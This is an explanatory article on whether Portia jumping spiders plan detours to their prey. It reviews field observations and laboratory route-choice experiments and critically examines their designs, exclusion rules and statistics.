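# Detour planning and foresight in Portia jumping spiders

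## Portia spiders and the question of planning

Portia is a genus of small jumping spiders that live in the warmer parts of Africa, Asia and Australia and feed mainly on other spiders. To reach its prey, a Portia often takes a long, indirect path, and it may be unable to see the prey for part of the way. Since the early 1990s, zoologists have asked whether the spider works out such a path before it sets off, or whether something simpler produces the same result. The question is interesting partly because the spider is so small that its whole brain would fit on the head of a pin.

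Most of the experiments come from Robert Jackson and his colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) review that work in *Arthropod Intelligence?* and note that most of it is based on five species. Two are East African (Portia africana and Portia schultzi), two are Asian (Portia labiata and Portia occidentalis), and the fifth is Portia fimbriata, represented by spiders from Australia. The Philippine spiders are called Portia labiata in older papers and Portia occidentalis in newer ones.

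### A spider that hunts spiders

An adult female Portia fimbriata has a body about 7 to 10 mm long, and males are smaller. Tufts of hair break up the spider's outline, so a resting or slow-moving Portia looks like a scrap of dead leaf. The jumping spider family, Salticidae, has more than 6,000 species, and most probably catch insects in the open without a web. Portia hunts in the open too, but it also invades other spiders' webs, where it plucks the silk to control the owner's movements. *Four new species of the jumping spider genus Portia*, a 2021 taxonomic paper, adds that Portia also builds large three-dimensional webs and that an invader will eat insects stuck in its victim's web. Portia still prefers spiders to insects.

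Spiders are dangerous prey. Some orb-weavers shake their webs so violently that an intruding jumping spider falls to the forest floor, according to Knowable Magazine. Spitting spiders eject a sticky gum that can trap a Portia at a distance. In laboratory tests, the prey killed the hunter in about 2.1% of pursuits by Portia labiata and injured it in a further 3.9%. At that death rate, half of a group of hunters would be dead after 33 pursuits each. The danger differs a good deal within the genus, and the Queensland population of Portia fimbriata had less than one death per thousand pursuits.

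Under these conditions the angle of approach matters. A Portia that walks straight across an orb-web alerts its prey through the silk, whereas one that climbs round the plant and descends on its own thread may not touch the web until the last moment. The longer route takes more time, and the prey may move while it is out of sight. Cross and colleagues suggest that the risk of being hunted by its own prey favoured the evolution of flexible methods of capture. That would explain why the ability to choose routes might be useful, but it is not evidence that the spider has this ability.

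### Sharp eyes with a narrow view

Jumping spiders usually have four pairs of eyes, with different functions. The two large principal eyes face forward and see fine detail. Nelson, in *A road map of jumping spider behavior* (2023), puts their best resolution at 0.04 degrees, which lets the spider distinguish two objects 0.12 mm apart from 200 mm away. Human eyes can resolve about 0.007 degrees, but they are much larger.

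This sharp vision comes with a narrow field of view, only 3 to 5 degrees wide. At 200 mm, that covers a patch of 10 to 17 mm, or one to two body lengths of the spider. Each principal eye is a long tube with a fixed lens at the front and a small movable retina at the back. Muscles can shift the retina by as much as 35 degrees, so the spider can look around somewhat without moving its body.

The three pairs of secondary eyes have fixed retinas and together see almost all the way around the spider. Their best-understood function is detecting motion. When something moves to one side of the spider, it turns until its principal eyes face the spot, and those eyes then pick up shape, colour and distance. Nelson warns against treating the secondary eyes as only motion detectors, since two of the pairs also have fairly good acuity.

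Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) used the turning response in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* ("araneophagic" means spider-eating). They hung a lure, a dead, preserved prey spider, from a human hair and jiggled it with a hidden magnetic coil every five seconds until the test spider turned towards it. A twig or stem gives no such movement cue, so to learn where one leads, the spider has to point its principal eyes along it, one stretch after another. To cover a quarter of the horizon, it would need 18 to 30 of its narrow fields of view side by side.

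Tarsitano and Jackson use the word "scanning" to mean that the spider stands more or less in one place, pivots, and fixates its principal eyes on one object after another. (Some vision researchers use the same word for the small movements of the retina inside the eye.) Nelson compares the spider's view to that of a person walking in dim moonlight with a bright torch, who sees colour and detail only in the small area lit by the beam and rough grey shapes everywhere else. Nelson reasons that to act on a scene inspected in this way, the spider presumably has to remember what it has already looked at. It may therefore be using memory before it takes its first step towards its prey.

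### Detour, planning and representation

Several terms in this field imply a conclusion. Cross and Jackson, in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019), avoid this by using "detouring" to mean only following an indirect path. The term then describes only the path, so it would apply even to a leaf blown around a tree trunk.

Planning means choosing a course of action before acting, using information about where the available actions lead. An animal that always turns left has settled its course before it moves, but it is not planning, because it has used no information about where left leads. An animal that tries one stem, finds a dead end and tries another is not planning either, because it uses such information only after acting.

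A representation is an internal state that stands in for something and guides behaviour when that thing is not perceived. A goal representation represents an outcome and helps select the actions that lead to it. For a hunting spider, the outcome would be something like reaching the prey at a certain place.

Either planning or goal representation can occur without the other. For example, a Portia on top of a post might see prey on a distant dish and two poles, only one of which connects to the dish. The spider picks the connected pole, climbs down and walks to it. It could see the prey while choosing, so it needed nothing to stand in for the prey. On the ground it can no longer see the prey, and it might be guided by a memory of the prey's position, of the pole's position as an intermediate destination, or merely of a direction in which to walk. Any of these would bring it to the right pole,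 but only the remembered prey position is a candidate for a goal representation. Conversely, a spider could remember its prey and search for it without a plan.

### Four ways to produce the same path

Suppose an observer in a forest sees a Portia face its prey, climb down out of sight, and reappear ten minutes later just above the prey. At least four processes could produce this behavior.

A spider that reaches prey by an elegant detour may have wandered at random until the prey came into view. Wolfgang Köhler, a psychologist who tested chimpanzees, dogs and chickens on detours in the early twentieth century, thought the shape of an animal's path would show whether it had succeeded by chance. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017) report in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* that he expected a real solution to be one continuous movement from the start, and a lucky one to consist of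 disconnected zigzags until the animal saw the food from beyond the barrier. A stricter test offers two routes, only one of which leads to prey, and hides the prey from an animal on the ground. If the animal is wandering at random, its choices should not change when the experimenter moves the prey to the other route, so wandering cannot explain choices that follow the prey.

A Portia spider could reach the start of a path by wandering. Of the spiders in Tarsitano and Jackson's experiment that chose neither route, 85% roamed the base of the apparatus and walked off it. To exclude chance arrivals, Cross and Jackson counted a choice only when the spider had approached the start of a path directly, without overshooting by more than 20 mm and doubling back. The rule works, but because it admits only spiders that walked fairly straight, their straightness can't count as a finding, and the argument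 depends entirely on which path they took.

An inherited fixed response, such as always heading for whichever object seems to bring the spider closer to the prey, would look more purposeful than wandering. David Hill, who studied other jumping spiders in the 1970s, thought a rule of this kind could explain their short detours. Researchers can test a fixed rule by building a layout in which it fails. On a reversed route, the spider must start out at more than 90 degrees from the direction of the prey, so heading for something nearer the prey takes it the wrong way. On a crossover route, it must pass the start of the wrong path before it reaches the start of the right one, so taking the first available pole also fails. Success on both kinds of route counts against both rules. Researchers can also put pieces of leaf where the prey would be. If the spiders still walk the same path, their choice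 of path on that apparatus does not depend on the prey.

Whether Portia's skill at detours is inborn is a separate question from whether it involves planning. Cross and colleagues argue that the skill is both innate and flexible. The two are compatible, because a spider could inherit a procedure for inspecting routes and picking one that connects to the prey. Such a procedure would meet the definition of planning given above. The rival explanation is a response that stays the same when the layout changes, whether it is inherited or learned.

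A learned habit is easier to rule out, at least in principle. An animal acting from habit keeps behaving the same way when circumstances change. Edward Thorndike found over a century ago that chickens which had used a detour some 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut opened later, and dogs also keep using a practised detour. A spider that takes the correct route on its first encounter with the apparatus cannot have learned that choice through practice there. The Portia experiments therefore use laboratory-reared spiders with no experience of such problems, and count one trial from each.

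Tarsitano and Jackson aborted a test if the spider stayed in its starting hole for 30 minutes or left the platform without scanning. They then tried the same spider again, up to four times a day for as long as four days, so some spiders may have become slightly familiar with the set-up before the trial that counted. The spiders could also have learned general lessons about climbing and gaps in their laboratory cages. Neither possibility would easily explain a preference for the one route that held prey, because the experimenters assigned the prey to a route at random.

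The remaining explanation, that the spider selects its route in advance, must also be open to refutation. It would be weakened if spiders did just as well without ever having seen how the poles connect to the prey, or if they turned out to select the route late. Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look back and forth before choosing, a behaviour psychologists call vicarious trial and error. A Portia that did the same on the ground might be choosing there, from memory, and the hour it had spent on the platform would then be weaker evidence of planning than it seems.

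Researchers disagree about which of these explanations should be the default. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, a 2017 paper that uses Portia as its worked example, argues that the starting hypothesis should draw on what biologists already know about an animal. Among arachnids, the brain region for learning and memory is largest in jumping spiders and wolf spiders, and the spiders that Portia hunts vary widely in behaviour and live in scattered patches. The paper treats both facts as reasons to expect flexible behaviour based on complex cognition.

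Robots, however, can solve a detour task without a programmed map or a stored position of the goal. Kabadayi and colleagues describe robots that first detected a goal through a barrier, then had to turn away from it and enter one of four compartments, two of which led to the goal. The robots chose correctly in 22 of 24 cases, about as well as chicks in the same apparatus and well above the 12 expected by chance. Feedback from their sensors and the walls of the box was enough. This does not show how chicks or spiders solve detours, but it does mean that a high score alone cannot show that an animal is using a representation.

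### Dogs at a fence

Detour problems are among the oldest tests in animal psychology. Kabadayi and colleagues count at least 127 studies on at least 96 species. The typical version is quite unlike the one for Portia. The experimenter puts food behind a wire fence or a sheet of clear plastic, and the animal has to walk or reach around the barrier. Köhler's dog had little trouble until the food lay directly behind the fence. It then kept pushing at the wire, according to *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*.

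The sight of the food hindered the dog. Dogs and cats get round an opaque barrier more easily than a transparent one of the same shape, and several species do better when the food is further away. Many researchers conclude that an animal may well know the way round but be unable to turn away from the visible food. They therefore use the task to measure impulse control, the ability to hold back a strong but useless response. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, from September 2026, still uses it this way.

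The Portia experiments had no barrier for the spider to push against. Tarsitano and Jackson note that their spiders needed a detour because there was no straight path to the lure, and they were reluctant to draw a close parallel with the vertebrate studies. The spider also loses sight of the lure once it leaves its platform, so it has no visible lure to resist for most of the walk. Kabadayi and colleagues place such tasks in a separate class, in which the animal sees the goal only at the start, and which they consider better suited to studying working memory (the short-term storage of information in use) and route planning.

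Cross and Jackson list the octopus with dogs and cats among animals faced with see-through barriers, but some of the octopus experiments are more like those with Portia. In these, the octopus saw its reward from the starting position, then entered an opaque corridor and had to choose between two exits without seeing the reward. It chose correctly in about three-quarters of trials.

Impulse may play some part in the spider's task too. Cross and Jackson say they saw little sign of it in their experiment, where Portia africana rarely leapt from the tower towards the prey. Yet when water blocked the direct route and only a roundabout walkway led to the prey, 22 of the 60 spiders that made a choice still went to the edge of the platform facing the prey.

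## Detours in the wild and the first two-route experiments

Robert Jackson came across Portia's long detours while working in the Queensland rainforest with Stimson Wilcox, a biologist from the State University of New York. They were there to record the vibrations that Portia fimbriata makes in other spiders' webs, but some of the Portia would stop, look at a web, then turn and walk away. In *What is that Spider Thinking?*, a magazine article from February 1995, Jackson recalls that this happened especially at the webs of Argiope appensa, an orb-weaver that builds on tree trunks.

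A Portia on the trunk could step into such a web, but it would rarely have time to start signalling, because Argiope appensa is extremely sensitive to anything foreign on its silk. Unless the Argiope is sure that the intruder is an insect, it rapidly and repeatedly flexes its legs, shaking the web until the Portia leaves or is thrown out. Jackson calls this defence "pumping".

Eventually the two men noticed where the departing spiders went. A Portia would walk up the trunk towards the web, stop, look around, and head off through the vines and other plants beside the tree, sometimes completely out of sight of the web. Later it would appear on a vine above the web. It then lowered itself on its own silk line, close to the web but not touching it, and swung in to attack when it was level with the prey.

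Animalwise's *Portia, Queen of Spiders* (2011) reprints a fuller description, which Wilcox and Jackson wrote for a 2002 book on animal cognition. In this version the Portia is already in the web, plucking the silk, when the resident rushes at it. The Portia scrambles to the edge of the web, turns to look over the scene, then heads away from the prey and around a large projection in the rock. About an hour later it appears on an overhang above the web and lowers itself to attack. The passage reads more like a composed scene than a field record, so it is better taken as an illustration than as data.

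*Observations in nature of detouring behaviour of Portia fimbriata*, a short paper by Jackson and Wilcox (1993), is the formal account of detours in the wild. Some of the detours were more than a metre long, at least 100 times the length of the spider's body, and some first led the spider away from its prey.

### What watching could not settle

Jackson wrote that he and Wilcox realised Portia "might be" making deliberate detours, and the caution was justified. An observer in a forest notices a spider that reappears above the web and swings in, but one that walks away and never returns just seems to have lost interest. Vines and branches surrounded many of these trees, so a spider that gave up on a web and climbed might quite often have ended up above it. To know whether successes were more common than chance would produce, one would need to record where every Portia that turned away from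 a web ended up.

A wild spider's history is also unknown. It may have hunted on the same trunk the day before. Portia fimbriata leaves chemical traces with its dragline, the thread it trails as it walks, so a spider that seemed to be following a plan might have been following its own old trail. Observers also cannot be certain what the spider saw on the way, because it might have seen the web through a gap in the leaves when they could not.

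Published accounts also differ somewhat on what the spiders in the field were choosing between. Tarsitano and Jackson described them as apparently choosing between routes that led to the prey and routes that did not. More than twenty years later, Cross and Jackson wrote that the most basic decision in the field, including in observations Jackson had published in 1992, was whether to take a detour or go straight to the prey when both ways led there. A spider that has already been thrown out of a web, or that avoids webs of a certain kind, could make that decision without working out where any vine leads. To test whether Portia can tell a route that leads to the prey from one that does not, researchers had to build both kinds.

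### From simple detours to a choice of routes

Michael Tarsitano and Jackson began with an easier problem, publishing a study in 1993 of how prey movement affects short, simple detours by jumping spiders. Together with David Hill's earlier work on the genus Phidippus, it suggested that many jumping spiders can follow an indirect route to prey, so the ability to make a detour does not set Portia apart. Hill's rule of heading for nearer objects can explain detours this simple.

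In 1994, Tarsitano and Jackson ruled out that explanation for Portia fimbriata by using a reversed route, which the spiders could complete. When the spiders reached the top of the first pole, they almost always turned to face the lure, which was visible from there. Tarsitano and Jackson interpreted this as checking that the prey was still present and the journey still worthwhile. The study did not show whether a spider could distinguish a route that led to the lure from one that did not.

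That was the purpose of the 1997 experiment, which used 624 adult females. The apparatus stood on a wooden board one metre square. The starting platform, in the middle, was a wooden cylinder 250 mm high and 50 mm across, with a hole in the top where the spider waited before the test. Two aluminium rods rose from the board, each forming a complete route. Each rod went straight up for 150 mm (the route's first pole), ran level for two stretches, rose another 160 mm, ran level for 190 mm, and dropped 110 mm to an opaque plastic dish.

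One dish held the lure, a dead spider of the species Eriophora pustulosa, which is about the size of an adult female Portia. Tarsitano and Jackson wanted prey that would be a good meal without being hard to catch. They glued the spider to a cork disc, sprayed it with adhesive to seal in any smell, and hung it 10 mm above the floor of the dish. The rim was 20 mm high.

These heights determined what the spider could see. The lengths of rod put the floor of the dish about 200 mm above the board. From the top of the platform, at 250 mm, the spider could look down over the rim and see the lure. The rim hid the lure when the spider was on the board or on the first level stretches of rod, at 150 mm. The spider could see the lure again only when it climbed the second vertical stretch, which rose to 310 mm.

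Tarsitano and Jackson built three designs, each in two mirror-image layouts. With the lure in either dish, that made 12 set-ups. Each route was either forward, meaning that its first pole was less than 90 degrees from the direction of the lure, or reversed. Some were also crossover routes. The lengths below are total rod lengths from the board to the dish.

| Design | One route | The other route |
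|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward, non-crossover, 870 mm | Forward, crossover, 870 mm |
| 2 | Forward, non-crossover, 860 mm | Reversed, non-crossover, 1,140 mm |
| 3 | Reversed, non-crossover, 1,250 mm | Reversed, crossover, 1,400 mm |

They also noted whether each route ran clockwise or anticlockwise away from the lure, as seen from the platform. The mirror images reversed this direction, so a general tendency to turn one way could not be mistaken for skill. Together, the 12 set-ups included every combination of forward or reversed, crossover or non-crossover, and clockwise or anticlockwise.

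### One trial on a reversed crossover route

The third design has the longest route. Suppose a random draw has put the lure in the dish at the end of that route. The experimenter wipes the apparatus with acetone to remove any trail from the previous spider, and puts a Portia that has not eaten for ten days into the starting hole under a clear cover. When the spider is quiet, the experimenter removes the cover.

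The spider walks out onto the platform and turns towards the jiggling lure, which then hangs still. As the spider scans, it can see the lure, two dishes and two winding rods. The rod that ends at the lure starts on the opposite side of the platform from the lure.

The spider climbs down to the board. To reach the correct pole it has to walk away from the lure, and while it faces that way its principal eyes cannot see the lure, the dish or the part of the rod that holds the dish up. On the way it comes to the other pole, which leads to the empty dish. The experimenter scores a wrong choice if the spider touches that pole first, and a correct choice if it walks past and touches the second pole.

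The spider's choice is scored when it touches the pole, but it still has a long way to go. It climbs 150 mm and then walks 350 mm and 440 mm along the level stretches without being able to see the lure. It does not rise above the rim of the dish until the next climb. The test ends when the spider attacks the lure, walks off the apparatus, or gives up by turning back along the rod or jumping down. The experimenter then offers it a live spider. If it does not stalk this prey, the test does not count, because it may not have been hunting in the first place.

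### Which pole the spiders touched

For each of the six layouts, Tarsitano and Jackson asked whether the spiders' choice of pole depended on which dish held the lure. In the first and third designs, a spider that always took the first pole it came to would be right in about half of the tests, but its choices would be unrelated to the lure's position.

In five of the six layouts, the choices depended on the lure, and the spiders that made a choice favoured the correct pole. This was true even in both layouts of the third design, where each route began by leading away from the prey.

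The exception was the layout of the second design in which the lure was at the end of the reversed route. So few spiders touched either pole that there was little to analyse, and Tarsitano and Jackson did not know why. The shape of the route is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the mirror-image layout and the longer reversed routes of the third design all gave significant results.

The lure's position influenced which pole a spider chose, and the spider could see the lure only from the platform. Something it learned there must therefore have affected what it did on the board. This is the experiment's main contribution, and none of the field observations could establish it. The experiment does not show whether the spider chose its pole on the platform or later, on the ground.

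The spider may not have relied on memory alone. Tarsitano and Jackson arranged for the dish to be out of sight of the principal eyes, but the secondary eyes see almost all the way round and might have kept the dish in view as a rough shape while the spider walked away from it. The spider could not have used them to see which dish held the lure, because the rims hid the lure, but they might have helped it keep track of a dish it had already picked out.

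### The spiders that chose neither pole

Most of the spiders never touched a pole, and even at the best time of day fewer than half did. Many touched one in the early morning, but none did by late morning. Between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., only five of 64 did. The proportion rose again from mid-afternoon and peaked at around four o'clock. Wild Portia fimbriata are most active in the early morning and late afternoon, so the laboratory spiders were probably following the same daily pattern.

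Tarsitano and Jackson had not expected this. They dropped the hour with the lowest rate of choosing, checked whether the remaining hours still differed, and repeated this until they did not. That removed everything between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. Choosing what to exclude after seeing the data is usually a reason for suspicion, but here it made little difference, because no test gained or lost significance when they put the midday spiders back.

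The results on route choice therefore describe a selected group. These spiders had scanned from the platform, were hungry enough to stalk live prey afterwards, took the test at a favourable hour and went on to touch a pole. Imagine that 100 spiders pass the first three of these filters, that 30 touch a pole, and that 21 of the 30 touch the correct one. The accuracy is 70%, yet only 21 of the 100 spiders have started along the route to the prey. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

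Excluding the unscored spiders could not easily have created the link between the lure's position and the choice of pole. The experimenters placed the lure at random, so spiders that knew nothing about its position would have touched the correct and incorrect poles equally often, however many dropped out. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that Portia reliably solves problems of this kind, because most of the spiders did not try or did not get far enough to be scored.

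Tarsitano and Jackson's rule about scanning also removed a useful comparison, because it excluded every test in which the spider left the platform without scanning. If the spiders that did not scan had chosen at random while the others chose well, that would have been good evidence that scanning mattered.

They found that the proportion of spiders that chose a pole varied greatly between set-ups, but found no evidence that accuracy differed among those that did choose. They proposed that Portia attempts a detour only when it can make out the correct route with enough confidence, so a difficult layout leads spiders to choose neither pole rather than the wrong one.

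The proposal fits the pattern, but so does a more mundane explanation. Some layouts may have made it easier for a spider to lose its bearings on the way down, or may have put the poles where fewer spiders came across them. The apparently steady accuracy is also weak evidence, because spiders made so few choices in some set-ups that a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Most of the undecided spiders wandered about the board and walked off it, which they might have done because they had judged the problem too hard or because they had forgotten where they were going.

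Other scientists tend to leave these spiders out when they describe the experiment. Lewicki, Olshausen and colleagues (2014), in *Scene analysis in the natural environment*, write that the spider climbs down and moves towards the pole that leads to the prey, even when that pole is on the opposite side of the arena. A reader would suppose that Portia generally does this, but only a minority of the spiders chose a pole, and most of that minority chose the one leading to the prey. *Extended spider cognition*, a review, cites the same experiment as a demonstration of route planning, which is also more than the choice of pole can establish.

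### The search for a simple rule

Tarsitano and Jackson had used so many set-ups partly to detect any simple rule the spiders might be following. If Portia had trouble with reversed routes or crossovers, for instance, a smaller proportion of spiders should have made a choice on those routes. They tried many analyses in different combinations and found no connection between the type of route and the proportion that chose. They concluded that the spider does not use any simple decision rule to choose its detours.

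That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Tarsitano and Jackson had sorted the routes by three properties that made sense to human designers, but the spiders may have been responding to something else, such as how much of a rod stood out against the background or whether a bend looked like a gap. A spider could follow a very simple rule about what to look at next, and that rule could still be unrelated to whether a route was forward or reversed. Tarsitano and Jackson seem to have had a similar thought. They suggested that it would be better to study the mechanisms behind the spider's scanning, and they did this next.

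### Spiders that turned back

Of the spiders that chose the correct pole, 44% went all the way to the lure and attacked it. Another 35% gave up before they reached the dish, in roughly equal numbers at each point along the way. The remaining 21% reached the dish but did not attack, perhaps because at close range the lure did not look or smell enough like living prey.

Almost half of the spiders on the wrong route gave up at the top of the first pole, nearly five times as many as at any other point. Far fewer of the spiders on the correct route stopped there, and the difference was much too large to put down to chance. The dish rims hid the lure from the top of both first poles, so failing to see it there cannot explain why spiders on the wrong route gave up more often. Tarsitano and Jackson wrote that it was not known how the spiders made this decision, and they offered no explanation.

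The spiders may have inspected the route again. From the top of the pole, a spider might well have seen the outside of the dishes and much of the rods, though not the lure. If it remembered which dish had held the prey, it could have traced the rod under its feet by eye and found that it led to the other dish. The spiders in the 1994 study regularly turned to look towards the prey at this point, so a second inspection there would not be surprising.

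Remembering the prey's direction might also have been enough. Hill's Phidippus spiders could turn towards prey they could no longer see, and a Portia with the same ability might compare the prey's direction with its own direction of travel along the rod. This comparison would be unreliable on rods that wound about as much as these did, which might explain why only half of the spiders turned back there.

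The mistake may instead have happened on the ground. A spider could have chosen the correct route from the platform but then walked to the wrong pole. At the top, its surroundings would not match the place it had been heading for. Its early retreat would then be a sign that it still had some record of the route it had meant to take.

Some spiders may have retreated early from the wrong pole without detecting a mistake. They may have lost track of the prey, bumped into the pole while wandering, and come back down when they found nothing at the top. But wanderers should bump into the correct pole just as often. Suppose that correct choices outnumbered wrong ones by two to one, that every spider on the wrong pole was a wanderer, and that half of the wanderers turned back at the top. Then about a quarter of the spiders on the correct pole should have turned back there too. The even rate of loss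 along the correct route suggests a figure nearer 6%. Wandering could therefore account for nearly all of the early retreats only if the preference for the correct pole was much stronger than two to one.

The last possible explanation requires no memory of the prey. A lure hung by a hair from the correct rod but not from the wrong one. Portia feels and makes tiny vibrations in silk when it hunts, so it might have felt a faint tremor in the metal if a draught stirred the lure. Some smell might also have escaped the layer of adhesive. Neither cue would explain how a spider picked the correct rod before touching it, but either might lead a spider already on that rod to keep going. An experimenter could test this by removing the lure after the spider had left the platform. A spider that relied on what it had seen from the platform should carry on as before, whereas one that depended on signals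 from the lure should turn back as readily on the correct route as on the wrong one.

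## Route experiments with the prey removed, and with other species

In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (2016), Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson removed the prey from the apparatus after the spider left its lookout, so nothing at the end of the route could give off a smell or shake the walkway. They tested 15 species, all from the Spartaeinae, a subfamily of jumping spiders that includes Portia and several other genera that eat spiders.

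Each trial began with the spider on top of a tower. From there it could see two boxes, both too far away to leap to, and a winding walkway to each. One box, chosen at random, held four lures made from Oecobius amboseli, a small spider that Portia africana commonly hunts in the wild. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down to a platform, walk away from them, and find the pole where the correct walkway began.

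The platform sat in a shallow pan of water. In earlier tests, other species had ignored the walkways that Portia used, according to the National Geographic report *Jumping Spiders Can Think Ahead, Plan Detours* (Greshko, 2016). These spiders all avoid getting wet, so the water left them few places to go except the walkways. In 1997, the spiders had stood on a dry board, and most of them never touched a pole.

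All 15 species took the walkway to the prey significantly more often than the other one. Some spiders were on crossover routes, where they came to the wrong walkway first. In a later review, Cross and colleagues reported totals of 251 correct choices and 15 incorrect (94% correct).

The review doesn't make clear which species those totals cover. It calls the test spider "Portia" throughout the passage, which suggests that the figures are for Portia alone, but it also presents them as the result of the whole study. The 266 choices would be about 18 per species if they were spread over 15 species, or about 53 per species if they came from five species of Portia. If the figures are for Portia alone, the other genera may have been much less accurate, because a species can do significantly better than chance with only 15 correct choices out of 20.

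The number of species varies between accounts. Greshko gives 14, and Cross and Jackson wrote in 2019 that they had tested "another five" species of Portia and nine from other genera, which also makes 14. The species missing from these totals could be Portia fimbriata, which Cross and Jackson had just discussed, but they do not say so.

Accounts of the second box differ too. The abstract of the 2016 paper says only that it held no prey. In their review, Cross and colleagues mention dead leaves in the main text and four pieces of green leaf in the caption to their drawing. Greshko also reports leaves. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, a 2023 review, describes an empty box. Leaves are more likely, since Cross and Jackson ran the experiment and co-wrote the review that mentions leaves.

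The contents matter because a spider choosing between a full box and an empty one could succeed by heading for the box with something in it. With leaves in the second box, the spider had to tell prey from other small objects, though colour alone might have been enough if the leaves were green. Cross and Jackson used leaves again in 2019 but chose brown ones to match the prey.

It is unclear how much the spider had to remember during its walk. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees* reports that spiders coming down the tower seemed intent on the start of the correct path, and treats this as a sign that they were holding a plan of action in working memory. But a spider that picked out a pole from the top and kept it in view all the way down would have planned its route without having to remember the prey or the walkway. Blocking its view of the poles for part of the descent would show whether it could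 find the right one from memory.

Spiders that took the wrong walkway often paused on it. Cross told Greshko that the spiders had not found what they expected there. Greshko gives no figure for pauses on the right walkway, so it is only an impression for now that spiders paused more on the wrong one. If they did, the contents of the boxes could not have been the reason, because both boxes were empty by then. More pausing on the wrong walkway would also fit the early retreats from the wrong route in 1997.

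### When the detour is unnecessary

The 2019 experiment used only Portia africana and tested whether the spider takes a detour when it does not need one. The test spiders were laboratory-reared juveniles, 4 mm long, with no experience of this prey or of avoiding water. A single walkway led from the platform to a display of nine Oecobius lures. Its three stretches totalled 315 mm, nearly 80 times the spider's length. In some trials, a causeway, which was a flat bridge 100 mm long, also ran straight from the platform to the display.

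The lures stayed in place this time, but a 30 mm wall hid them from any spider that had left the tower. In control trials, Cross and Jackson replaced the lures with nine discs of dead leaf. A spider could leave the apparatus by climbing a low "exit wall" at the end of the platform furthest from the display.

The table shows which part of the apparatus each spider stepped onto first. The front edge is the side of the platform facing the display, where the causeway began if there was one. The numbers in brackets are how many of those spiders then reached the display within 45 minutes without doubling back.

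| Scene | Causeway | Front edge | Walkway | Exit wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 (41) | 11 (2) | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 (12) | 12 |
| Leaves | Present | 15 (13) | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The two rows with prey differ only in whether there was a causeway, which gave the spider a direct path. Most spiders went straight ahead when there was a causeway, and most took the walkway when there wasn't. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. It also counts against a simple explanation of the 2016 result, that the spiders always began by walking away from their prey. That habit might have worked in the 2016 experiment, where the correct pole lay away from the prey, but Portia africana evidently doesn't have it, because it walked towards the prey when it could.

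This comparison does not show when the spiders chose their route. The tower stood only 10 mm from the front edge, so a spider at its foot could probably see whether a causeway or water lay ahead. It might have come down intending to walk straight to the prey, noticed the water, and gone to the walkway instead. Cross and Jackson could have tested this by adding or removing the causeway during the descent, much as they had removed the prey in 2016. A spider that had chosen its route on the tower would then tend to go to the wrong place.

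Of the 141 spiders that saw prey in the display, 49 took the walkway. None of the 49 that saw leaves did, so the spiders were not taking the walkway simply because it was an attractive place to walk. Smell is an unlikely explanation, because Cross and Jackson had kept the lures in ethanol and sprayed them with lacquer.

However, the leaves may have changed the spider's motivation as well as its view. When there was no causeway, 21 of the 25 spiders that had seen leaves went out by the exit wall. Seeing prey might make a hungry spider more willing to explore any nearby path, even if it has not worked out where the path goes. A walkway with a visible gap would have been a useful control. The 2016 experiment partly addresses this problem, because it offered two walkways and only one led to prey.

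The causeway attracted spiders even when they had seen no prey. After seeing leaves, 15 of 24 spiders went to the front edge when the causeway was there, compared with 4 of 25 when it was not. Those that stepped onto it were about as likely to cross as the spiders that had seen prey (13 of 15, against 41 of 49). Cross and Jackson think the spiders that had seen leaves were using it as another way out. Some of the 49 that had seen prey may have been doing the same, so the walkway figures are better evidence about hunting than the causeway figures.

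### The spiders that went to the water's edge

With prey in view and no causeway, 38 spiders chose the walkway and 22 went to the front edge, where there was only water ahead of them. Cross and Jackson write that significantly more chose the walkway, but they report no test of this difference. The preference is borderline on two simple tests. If the spiders were equally likely to choose either, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.04 by a chi-square test and about 0.05 by an exact binomial test.

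However, 38 out of 60 is probably a better result than a comparison with even odds suggests. The front edge was close to the tower and ran the whole width of the platform, whereas the entrance to the walkway was further away and only 10 mm wide, so a wandering spider should have reached the front edge much more often.

The obvious explanation for the other 22 is that the prey drew them towards it, but the leaf trials support this only weakly. About 31% of all the spiders that saw prey without a causeway went to the front edge, compared with 16% of those that saw leaves, and chance could easily produce that difference in groups of this size. The trial also ended as soon as a spider stepped onto the edge, so some may have gone there to inspect the water and would have turned back to the walkway if the trial had continued.

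Only 12 of the 38 spiders on the walkway were counted as reaching the display, and this is harder to explain away. The scoring was strict, since a spider that went back to an earlier stretch and did not return to its place within 30 seconds counted as having doubled back, even if it reached the display later. The walkway was also about three times as long as the causeway. Even so, only one in six of the 72 spiders that saw prey and had no direct path to it took the detour and completed it under these rules.

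Cross and Jackson found no evidence that the presence of a causeway affected whether spiders completed the walkway, and suggest that spiders which reached the walkway "simply followed" it. But only 11 spiders took the walkway when the causeway was present, too few for a useful comparison, and most of the spiders on the walkway did not follow it to the end. The evidence from the spiders' first choice still stands, but a full account of planning in Portia would have to explain why whatever led them to the walkway was often not enough to make them complete it.

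### How the rules filter the sample

Cross and Jackson counted a spider that they put on the tower only if it stood on top for at least 10 minutes and left within an hour. Before leaving, it also had to spend at least 240 seconds in total with its principal eyes pointed at the display box, the stretches of the walkway and the front edge. It then had five minutes to reach the platform. Its approach had to be direct, staying within the 20 mm limit on overshooting and never facing 45 degrees or more away from its destination for longer than a minute. The 2016 experiments had corresponding rules.

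Because of the 240-second rule, the results describe spiders that had already looked at the scene for a long time. The rule makes sense if the aim is to find out what Portia can do with the information, but like the scanning rule in 1997, it leaves no comparison group of spiders that looked only briefly.

The direct-approach rule keeps out chance arrivals, but it can also make the spiders look more accurate than they are. Suppose that 200 spiders come down a tower to a choice of two walkways. Half of them have picked a walkway and go straight to it, and 95 of these 100 are right. The other half wander, but 20 of them happen to approach a walkway directly, and 10 of those are right. The experimenter accepts 120 trials and finds that 88% of the choices are correct. Had every wanderer counted when it eventually touched a walkway, the figure would have been about 73%. (These numbers are invented.)

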